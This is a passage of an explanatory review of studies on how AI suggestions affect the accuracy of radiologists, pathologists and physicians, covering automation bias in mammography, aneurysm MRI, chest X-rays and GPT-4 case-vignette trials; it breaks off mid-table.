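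Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested whether the timing of a wrong AI suggestion matters. Between March and June 2024, six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms, first unaided and later with AI. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, radiologists who saw the altered recommendation before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it only after giving their own opinion, they switched from a correct answer towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

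Forming an opinion first, as in second-reader use, therefore gave these readers little or no protection. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a radiologist who saw the recommendation first might have chosen the neighbouring category without it. The least experienced readers followed wrong advice more often than the most experienced (41.7% versus 30.0% when the advice came first), but each group had only two readers.

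### A commercial system's real errors

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that a commercial system had made. Their ten readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. In 2024 and 2025, they read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with software from the company Lunit. The software gave suspicious regions a score from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more. A camera tracked the readers' eyes.

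Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of those cancers. It had also put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. Researchers used pathology results or three years of follow-up to determine which answers were correct.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers found) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI falsely marked, median specificity rose from 21% (three women correctly cleared) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, gives p-values of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity and 0.004 for the rise in specificity, so neither change is likely to be chance variation between the two readings.

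The eye tracker recorded much smaller changes. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without (a fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot). On healthy cases with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Correct AI output did not change how readers looked at the images.

Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attribute the missed cancers to readers searching less when the AI failed to mark the right area. The data fit that explanation but do not establish it. The lower fixation rate amounts to about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading, which could matter a lot if that fixation would have landed on the cancer. But the readers may have looked straight at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. To separate the two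 explanations, researchers would have to compare how long each reader looked at the cancer with and without AI.

Median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Checking marks takes time, but mammograms with many marks probably contain more that needs checking anyway, so some of the extra nine seconds may not be due to the AI.

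The order of the readings is a more serious problem, because everyone read without AI first and with AI second. In the second session, the readers found fewer of the missed cancers and cleared more of the healthy women, but this would also have happened if they had simply become less inclined to recall women. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from the AI. A general shift alone seems unlikely to halve the number of cancers found, but it could account for part of the drop.

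### Missing flags and false flags

Taken at face value, Taib and colleagues' results mean that missing flags mislead experienced readers but false flags do not. A plausible reason is that a radiologist can look at the place a false flag marks and recognise harmless tissue. To catch a missing flag, she has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI.

Yet the false flags in this study may have been reassuring. In one example that AuntMinnie reproduces, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A reader already worried about a shadow could easily take a score of 10 or 35 to mean that it was probably harmless. If most of the false flags had such low scores, then in both groups of cases the readers moved towards an AI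 assessment of low suspicion. The difference between missing and false flags would then come largely from the decision to display marks with scores as low as 10. False flags with scores of 80 or 90 would be a much better test of whether readers can resist them.

Specificity also rose from a very low level. Without AI, the readers had wrongly recalled most of these healthy women, and with it they still recalled about 60% of them. These mammograms evidently looked suspicious to people too, which left plenty of room for improvement. On mammograms that radiologists find easy to clear, a false flag from the AI could only make their decisions worse.

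*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found that false flags clearly misled inexperienced radiologists. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in an artery of the brain, which can burst. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans, with and without a commercial program called mdbrain (version 4). Ten of the scans had at least one false flag. In each session, the radiologists used the AI for some scans and not for others, so that a general change between sessions would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. When they used the AI, they had to look at its marks before the original images.

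Each experience group had three readers, and each reader rated ten places with false flags, giving 30 ratings per group. The least experienced group, residents with up to a year of neuroradiology, chose "certainly normal" in 19 of the 30 ratings without AI but only 7 with it. The middle group went from 18 to 14, which was not a statistically significant change, and the most experienced group stayed at 19. With AI, the residents also recommended a follow-up MRI in 21 of the 30 ratings, up from 9 without it. Kim and colleagues' tests treated every rating as a separate observation, although each reader supplied ten of them, so their p-values are probably too small, but the change among the residents is still too large to dismiss.

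The same residents benefited most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few cases this could be chance. A hospital might accept that trade for a dangerous condition, but false flags would be a much bigger burden outside the experiment. Kim and colleagues consider a system with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity in a population where 2% have an aneurysm. Only about one in ten of its flags would be correct. (They give one in nine, but that is the ratio of correct to false flags.)

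Kim and colleagues did not test readers on aneurysms that the AI missed. Many of their readers assumed that a commercial product must have been designed for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might overlook. A radiologist with that attitude would be prone to the kind of miss that Taib and colleagues found. Two readers also said they would feel obliged to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. An experienced radiologist could therefore recognize a false flag and still order an unnecessary scan.

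### Where readers look when the AI is usually right

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) compared ordinary reading with and without AI, and was not designed to show readers wrong suggestions. Twelve breast screening radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI system was already approved for use in the United States and Europe.

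| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |

With AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the cancers and looked directly at about a seventh less of the breast. They saw more of the breast than this measure counts, because it leaves out anything more than 2.5 degrees from the centre of gaze. Gommers and colleagues call the search with AI more efficient, and their accuracy results support them. The radiologists' gaze did not reach the cancers any faster, so the improvement seems to have come from examining them for longer.

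The same habit would be harmful if the cancer lay outside the marked areas. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low AI scores probably reassured readers and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases. A cancer with a low score would get the same quick look. She acknowledges that wrong AI output could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because AI has matched radiologists in several studies. That is not very reassuring, because the unaided radiologists in her study missed 18% of the cancers, and an AI that was only as good would miss about as many.

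The two eye-tracking studies do not together show that AI causes misses by narrowing the radiologist's search. Taib and colleagues saw changes in gaze only when the AI was wrong, whereas Gommers and colleagues averaged over all their cases and found that radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI. The studies also used different measures. Neither has shown that a radiologist who looked at less of the breast was more likely to miss the particular cancer that the AI had failed to mark.

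### Smaller effects in radiography and pathology

Wrong suggestions sometimes do less damage than they did in the mammography experiments. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 online study of 40 radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 radiography students. Each participant saw three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first judged the images unaided, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced a neural network, and finally saw the network's conclusion with a percentage confidence. The network had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

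When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% before they saw any of its output to 62.6% after they had seen all of it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%. Only the rise was statistically significant. The fall was larger among students (from 59.0% to 49.4%) than among qualified radiographers (from 68.6% to 64.3%), and students also changed their minds more often.

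A loss of about five points is much smaller than the 32 in Taib and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that participants gave their own answer first, although that did not help much in Milan. They also had reason to doubt the AI. For one examination with an abnormality, the network gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 points in both groups over the study. If people stop believing a poor system, each of its errors may do less damage than an error by a good one.

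Before seeing any AI output, the participants did better on the examinations the network got wrong than on those it got right. Its mistakes were therefore not concentrated on cases that people find difficult, which may help explain why overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.6% even with this weak network. The absolute scores are a poor guide to clinical work, because more than 40% of the participants viewed the images on a mobile phone and each judged only three examinations.

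In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how AI suggestions influence experts when the suggestions are numbers rather than flags. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI, which was accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the rest. In each session, the experts made half of their estimates under time pressure.

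Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing, and for one common method the threshold is 25%. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 7% of the AI-assisted estimates (about 39 of 560), an expert switched from the correct side to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was on the wrong side. Average accuracy nevertheless improved with the AI.

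To measure the pull, they modelled each final estimate as a weighted average:

$$F=(1-w)\cdot I+w\cdot A$$

Here $I$ is the expert's initial estimate, $A$ is the AI's, $F$ is the final one and $w$ is the weight on the AI. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. With equal weights, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would settle on 30%. If the true value were 22%, this shift would turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

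Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI more weight, though still slightly less than their own estimates. Overturned decisions were no more frequent, but the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight as evidence of anchoring, but it could equally be sensible use of advice. They point out that two independent estimates of similar quality deserve equal weight. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's opinion. To demonstrate anchoring in the strict sense, the researchers would have had to use a number that the experts knew was meaningless. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who estimates 24% one day can easily say 27% two weeks later.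 As in Taib and colleagues' study, nobody repeated the task without AI, so the size of that share is unknown.

### How laboratory conditions affect the results

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong on between a quarter and half of the cases. Radiologists who notice this should trust the AI less, so the experiments could understate how readily they would follow the same software at work, where it is right nearly all the time. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 14 of the 20 cases that counted as negative for the AI were cancers, compared with about one in 790 in the earlier screening example.

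Other differences have the opposite effect. A missed cancer in an experiment harms nobody, so participants may accept a suggestion that they would check more carefully for a real patient. Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers were more thorough than usual, because they were told to look for aneurysms and had no patients waiting. Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience of using AI, and more practice might make them either warier or more trusting. Because these influences run in both directions, the laboratory figures can't be treated as either a minimum or a maximum.

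*Augmentation or erosion?* classes findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing, because they come from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses. That seems right for estimates of the size of the effect. The evidence is stronger that wrong AI output can change trained readers' decisions, since it did so in mammography and brain MRI and with both invented and real errors. Less experienced readers were easier to mislead in every study that compared the groups, although most of the groups were tiny.

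### How much the AI must help to make up for its misses

Radiologists could lose a lot of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI misses and still find more cancers overall, if the AI helps enough with the rest. Let $m$ be the share of cancers that the AI misses, $c$ the number of percentage points of sensitivity that readers lose on those cancers, and $g$ the number they gain on the others. The losses and gains cancel out when

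$$g=\frac{m}{1-m}\cdot c$$

With Taib and colleagues' loss of 32 points, the required gains are:

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 8.0 points |
| 35% (as in Taib and colleagues' test set) | 17.2 points |

In the example with 10,000 women, the AI missed 12 of 60 cancers. Radiologists would find about four fewer of those 12 if their detection rate fell by 32 percentage points, and about four more of the other 48 if it rose by 8 points.

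The calculation is only illustrative. The 32 points are a difference between two medians from ten readers and 14 cancers, and the loss in practice could be very different. It cannot exceed the readers' unaided sensitivity. If radiologists working alone would find only 20% of the cancers that an AI misses in routine screening, they can lose at most 20 points. The 14 cancers in the study were evidently easier to find than that, since the typical reader found ten of them unaided.

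Readers who already find 95% of the cancers that the AI flags can gain at most 5 points on those cancers. If the AI missed 20% of cancers, that gain would not make up for a 32-point loss on the ones it missed. The AI therefore helps most when it flags cancers that radiologists would otherwise overlook. The formula leaves out false alarms. A hospital might accept slightly lower sensitivity in return for far fewer unnecessary recalls, or the reverse.

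In Gommers and colleagues' study, readers' overall sensitivity rose by 5.5 points with AI support. That change already reflects any cancers they missed by following the AI, so the gains seem to have outweighed the losses, although the p-value of 0.06 leaves some doubt. Sensitivity was also higher with AI support in MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Swedish breast screening.

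## Experiments that compare radiologists with and without AI predictions

Taib and colleagues chose the cases for their mammography experiment so that the AI was wrong on 28 of 60. This makes the harm from its errors easy to measure, but reveals little about whether a department using the software would read scans better overall. To find that out, researchers have to let the AI make mistakes at its natural rate and compare readers' average accuracy with and without it.

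### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues, whose updating equation appeared earlier, ran such an experiment with 227 radiologists. They released their first results in 2023 and a revised analysis in August 2026. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before.

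The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. Each X-ray came alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of its output and had to answer questions about it correctly, so confusion about the tool is unlikely to explain the results. CheXpert is now old, and a current model might have a different effect.

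To guard against the effects of memory and practice, Agarwal and colleagues used three arrangements:

| Radiologists | What each one read |
|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| 33 | 60 patients four times each, once in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 35 | 50 patients twice each, first without AI and then with it |

The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading every X-ray together with the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability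 was above 50%. A radiologist's error was the difference between their estimate and this standard (100% for present, 0% for absent), so a 30% estimate for a condition judged absent was off by 30 points.

By this standard, CheXpert alone had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so its predictions could have helped most of them. A statistical model that combined its scores with the radiologists' unaided probabilities reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments also contained information that the AI's scores lacked.

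Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to CheXpert's, reducing the average gap by 18.3%, from about 21 percentage points to 17. But their accuracy did not improve. Their average error was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone, and adding the AI raised it by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to +1.1. An improvement of more than about half a point is therefore unlikely. Clinical history reduced the error slightly, by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

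The results were similar in all three arrangements. Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not detectably change how the AI affected them.

### Why the gains and losses cancelled out

Seeing CheXpert's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a probability close to zero, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure without the AI, but made those who were already confident that a condition was absent less accurate.

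Correct updating would not cause such losses on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to signal dependence neglect, the double-counting described earlier. One piece of evidence comes from cases where the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. Such a score looks like a reason for concern, because only about 15% of the X-rays were typically positive for each of these two findings, and the radiologists raised their estimates on average. Combining the two opinions correctly would have lowered the estimates, as in the earlier example of the radiologist who saw a dense shadow and then a score of 40%.

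To test this explanation, they grouped the readings by how a reader who ignored the overlap would use the AI's score. They then compared the radiologists' change in error with that of a statistical model that combined the evidence correctly.

| A reader who ignores the overlap would | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the right way, without going too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
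| Move the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Move the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighting the actual changes by their shares of the readings gives a total change in error of about +0.2 points, because smaller losses on the rest cancel out a large improvement on a quarter of the readings. With correct updating, the total would be −7.7 points, which would remove about a third of the average error.

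That last figure probably exaggerates what the AI could contribute. The statistical model learned from the specialists' judgments, so it could also correct the radiologists' habit of overestimating probabilities. On average, they reported 23% for findings that the specialists judged present in about 15% of cases. Correcting that habit would reduce the error even without AI. The actual losses in the table don't depend on the ideal reader's performance, although the readings were grouped using the model.

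### How much weight the AI received

Estimating the weights in the updating equation requires radiologists who read the same patient with and without AI. Sixty-eight radiologists did so, supplying 11,420 pairs of probabilities. The best-fitting version assumes that radiologists ignore the overlap, and it gives the weights quoted earlier, $b=0.26$ for the AI's evidence and $d=0.88$ for the radiologist's own. With that value of $b$, AI evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

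The evidence for underweighting is weaker than these numbers suggest. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the specialists found disease, which changed the estimates to $b=0.60$ and $d=0.64$. Radiologists still gave both sources less than full weight, but they gave their own assessments barely more weight than the AI's. The version in which they ignored the overlap still fitted best. Double-counting therefore seems better supported than underweighting, and a hospital would be relying on the weaker finding if it concluded from this experiment that its radiologists simply need to trust AI more.

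### Letting the AI's score decide who reads the scan

If radiologists sometimes do worse with the AI's prediction, it makes sense to show it to them only when it helps. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for choosing, at each AI score, between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, based on which has the lowest total cost of errors and reading time. They valued a reading at $10, roughly what they paid, and inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. They tried a range of dollar values for a missed diagnosis.

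For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If that cost is very high, radiologists read 51% of cases, most of them without AI. The policy that minimises errors saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per case.

A policy that assigns each case to the radiologist, the AI or both together would rarely choose both, because at most AI scores one of them does better alone. When the AI is nearly certain that a condition is absent, seeing its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone is more accurate still. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing the prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the policy would assign far more cases to both. Even then, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, it would leave 21% of cases to the AI alone, because the radiologist would never change the AI's decision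 in those cases.

This is a calculation from experimental data, and no radiologist has worked under the policy. It also treats one finding at a time. Using AI to assess airspace opacity saves little time if a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a fracture or a collapsed lung. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases that were difficult for the AI, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave to later work. The division of cases between AI and radiologists depends on how accurate each is, so a hospital would have to recalculate it for newer software.

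### Which radiologists benefit

A hospital could also show AI predictions only to the radiologists who benefit from them, if it could identify those radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to do this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reanalysing data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 chest conditions. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

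Less experienced readers were easier to mislead in the experiments with wrong suggestions, but a reader who is easily swayed also gains more when the AI is right, as the residents did in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study. Whether such a reader benefits overall depends on how often the AI is right.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both the experiment and the reanalysis, says in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that "some are helped while others are hurt by it". In the August 2026 analysis, 48% of radiologists did better with AI. About half would appear to improve by chance even if the AI affected nobody, so that figure alone is not evidence that radiologists differ. The stronger evidence is that the estimated weights still varied between radiologists after Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for sampling error. But most radiologists read only 30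 patients with AI and 30 without, too few to say with much confidence whether AI helps a particular radiologist.

Knowing how accurate one is may be more useful than experience. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), as cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own accuracy gain more from AI. A plausible reason is that they know which of their readings are unreliable, so they can follow the AI on those and ignore it on the others.

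### Studies that found improvements

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, found clearer benefits, mainly for trainees. Between May and August 2023, 17 radiologists at a Singapore hospital read 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They read all the mammograms without AI, then again after a month's break with FxMammo (version 1.1.0), which shows a heat map and risk scores.

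| Group | Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 9 | 56.9% | 61.6% | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Senior residents | 4 | 55.4% | 64.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Consultants | 4 | 68.5% | 70.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant for both groups of residents but not for the consultants. The AUC, the study's primary measure, did not improve significantly in either resident group (p = 0.38 for juniors and 0.13 for seniors). The abstract's statement that AI "significantly improved diagnostic performance" among residents is therefore true only of sensitivity and overall accuracy.

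The residents may also have improved for reasons unrelated to AI. They were still in training, and before using the AI they had just read 500 mammograms and spent several more weeks in the programme. This practice would help residents more than consultants, and Goh and colleagues attribute that same pattern to AI. As in Taib and colleagues' study, no control group read the mammograms twice without AI.

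Even with AI, the residents were less accurate than the software alone. FxMammo had an AUC of 0.93, while junior residents using it reached 0.86 and senior residents about 0.88. As with CheXpert, the readers left much of the AI's information unused.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a larger improvement among pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope. Eight pathologists assessed 658 lung cases with and without a new AI model called PulmoFoundation, with four weeks between the two assessments. With the model, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time to a diagnosis fell by 18.3%. Because this was a randomised crossover trial, practice is a less likely explanation for the improvement than it was in the Singapore study.

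The AI's accuracy may explain much of the difference from the chest X-ray experiment. One of the four tasks was to tell cancers that began in the lung from cancers that had spread there. In an earlier test on biopsies, PulmoFoundation and four rival models all separated these two groups perfectly. If the AI was nearly as good on the trial's cases, the pathologists could do well by following it and rarely faced the difficult decision of when to overrule it. In the chest X-ray experiment, CheXpert was better than most radiologists but wrong often enough for that decision to matter.

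Guo and colleagues also report that the pathologists agreed with each other more when they had AI. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.55 to 0.76. This is weaker evidence of benefit than the rise in accuracy, because readers who all follow the same AI will agree more even when it is wrong.

Pooled studies don't show a general benefit from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis on a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices, found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians with AI remained less accurate than senior clinicians with AI. The type of scan and the seniority of the reader together explained about half of the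 variation in AI-assisted accuracy between studies, so a result from one kind of scan and one group of readers is a poor guide to another.

### How the reference standard affects the results

The finding that CheXpert outperformed 78% of radiologists depends on whose judgment counts as correct. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis in their appendix with several other standards. Two used the average opinion of the experiment's other radiologists when they read without the AI's prediction.

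| Who sets the standard | Radiologists less accurate than the AI | Effect of AI on error | Effect of clinical history on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, yes or no | 78% | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Five specialists, average probability | Not applicable | −0.6 points | −0.7 points |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 points | +0.3 points |

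Each effect is for adding that one item to the X-ray. The estimated effect of AI ranges from a slight benefit to a moderate harm. No row shows a large benefit, so the main conclusion still holds, but the claim that the AI is better than most radiologists does not hold under every standard.

The last column shows that clinical history reduced error only when the people who set the standard had also read it. It made no clear difference when the standard came from colleagues who saw only the X-ray. The Mount Sinai specialists had read the history, so part of its apparent value could come from readers agreeing with people who had the same notes. The history may still help, since the notes contain real information about the patient, but this overlap makes the 4.0% reduction harder to interpret.

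The same problem affects the AI, because every standard in the table consists of human opinions formed without it. If CheXpert detected something real that most radiologists overlook, its answer would count as a mistake under these standards, and so would the answer of any radiologist who followed it. Using the participants' own verdicts as the standard is especially likely to penalise AI use, because the AI moves readers' answers away from those of their unaided colleagues.

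A standard can also favour the AI if it comes from the same source as the AI's training labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) examined this risk in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. The X-rays came from the same public collection as the labels used to train the AI. If those labels tend to call early arthritis healthy, the AI learns to do so too, and a student who copies its mistake is marked correct.

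AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002) when the researchers scored their answers against the collection's labels. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the X-rays independently. This panel considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% (p = 0.178). Most of the apparent benefit came from the uncertain X-rays.

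But the panel is not clearly a better standard. Its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases, with a kappa of 0.38 on whether arthritis was present. Dropping almost half of the X-rays also made any benefit harder to detect, and the odds ratio fell only from 1.23 to 1.16. On the 27 X-rays that remained, someone who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, about the same as the students without AI. The experiment shows that changing the standard can change a study's conclusion, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with trained clinicians.

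Results can also mislead when a study uses expert opinion as its standard but describes them in terms of disease. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten Romanian residents assess 223 breasts, first alone and then with software called BreastView (version 1.1.0). Sensitivity for suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The standard was the opinion of two experts, which nobody checked against biopsies, so the rise does not show that the residents found more cancers. They became better at recognising what experts consider suspicious, as Cîrlig and colleagues point out. If the experts marked a harmless shadow as suspicious, a resident who came to agree with them counted as improving. The study also had no group that reread the images without AI.

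Biopsies and follow-up avoid these problems because they establish whether the woman had cancer. Goh and colleagues used both in Singapore, but their choice of cases introduced a different bias. They included a cancer only if tissue results came within three months of the mammogram, so doctors had found every cancer in the set promptly. In the study's table, 248 of the 250 cancers are in BI-RADS category 4 or 5, the two categories that call for a biopsy. The three-month limit excluded cancers that the hospital's radiologists had missed and that surfaced a year later, which are the cancers where a second opinion from AI would help most.

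## Case-vignette trials of ranked diagnoses and treatment advice

Researchers use case vignettes, which are written patient cases, to test how an LLM's ranked diagnoses and treatment advice affect physicians. A vignette usually describes a real patient's symptoms, examination and test results, with identifying details removed. Researchers randomly assign physicians to work through the cases with or without an LLM. Graders score the written answers without knowing who had the LLM.

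The physician and the LLM read the same text, so the LLM has no extra facts about the patient. It can still add knowledge of diseases that would explain the case, and may add a lot when a general physician meets a rare disease.

### How researchers score a differential

The simplest measure is top-*n* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *n* entries on the list. Adding entries to the end of a short list can raise its top-10 accuracy but never lower it, although in a clinic each extra diagnosis may lead to more tests.

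Some researchers score the reasoning as well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked physicians to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. (This is a different Goh from the lead author of the Singapore mammography study.) Each case is worth 19 points:

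| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Only two points depend on the final diagnosis, and a physician who chooses a plausible second-best answer still gets one of them. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the physician diagnosed three in four patients correctly. Twelve points are for findings that support or oppose a diagnosis, which favours anyone who writes them out in full.

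### GPT-4 with physicians and alone

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in November and December 2023 with 50 US physicians, 24 of them residents. All could use search engines and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from an unpublished collection that an earlier study had used to test diagnostic software, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers also replaced giveaway terms with plain descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

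The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30) because the researchers ran GPT-4 on the six cases only three times.

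Goh and colleagues offer prompting as one explanation for why physicians gained so little from GPT-4 when it did so well alone. They had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several drafts, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used ChatGPT or used it less than once a month. Physicians who used it more often scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others gained nothing, but both estimates are too uncertain to confirm that practice helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two more possibilities, that physicians anchored on their first differential or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The review notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

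Part of the gap may have little to do with diagnostic skill. GPT-4 can list a full set of findings for and against three diseases in seconds, while a physician with about ten minutes per case may lose points by leaving out findings that seem too obvious to type.

Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes the same pattern in a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. One explanation in the article is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. It is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts. This tendency can sometimes be useful, though. In the experiments with wrong AI suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were usually the hardest to mislead.

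### Whether the AI or the physician answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tried to close the gap by changing how physicians used the model. They reused the six vignettes and the 19-point scoring. Their system was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions and no further training. It gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, then compared its answers with the physician's in a table, with criticism of each diagnosis.

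Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians used the system in one of two orders. The 27 in the first-opinion group saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The 43 in the second-opinion group answered with ordinary resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
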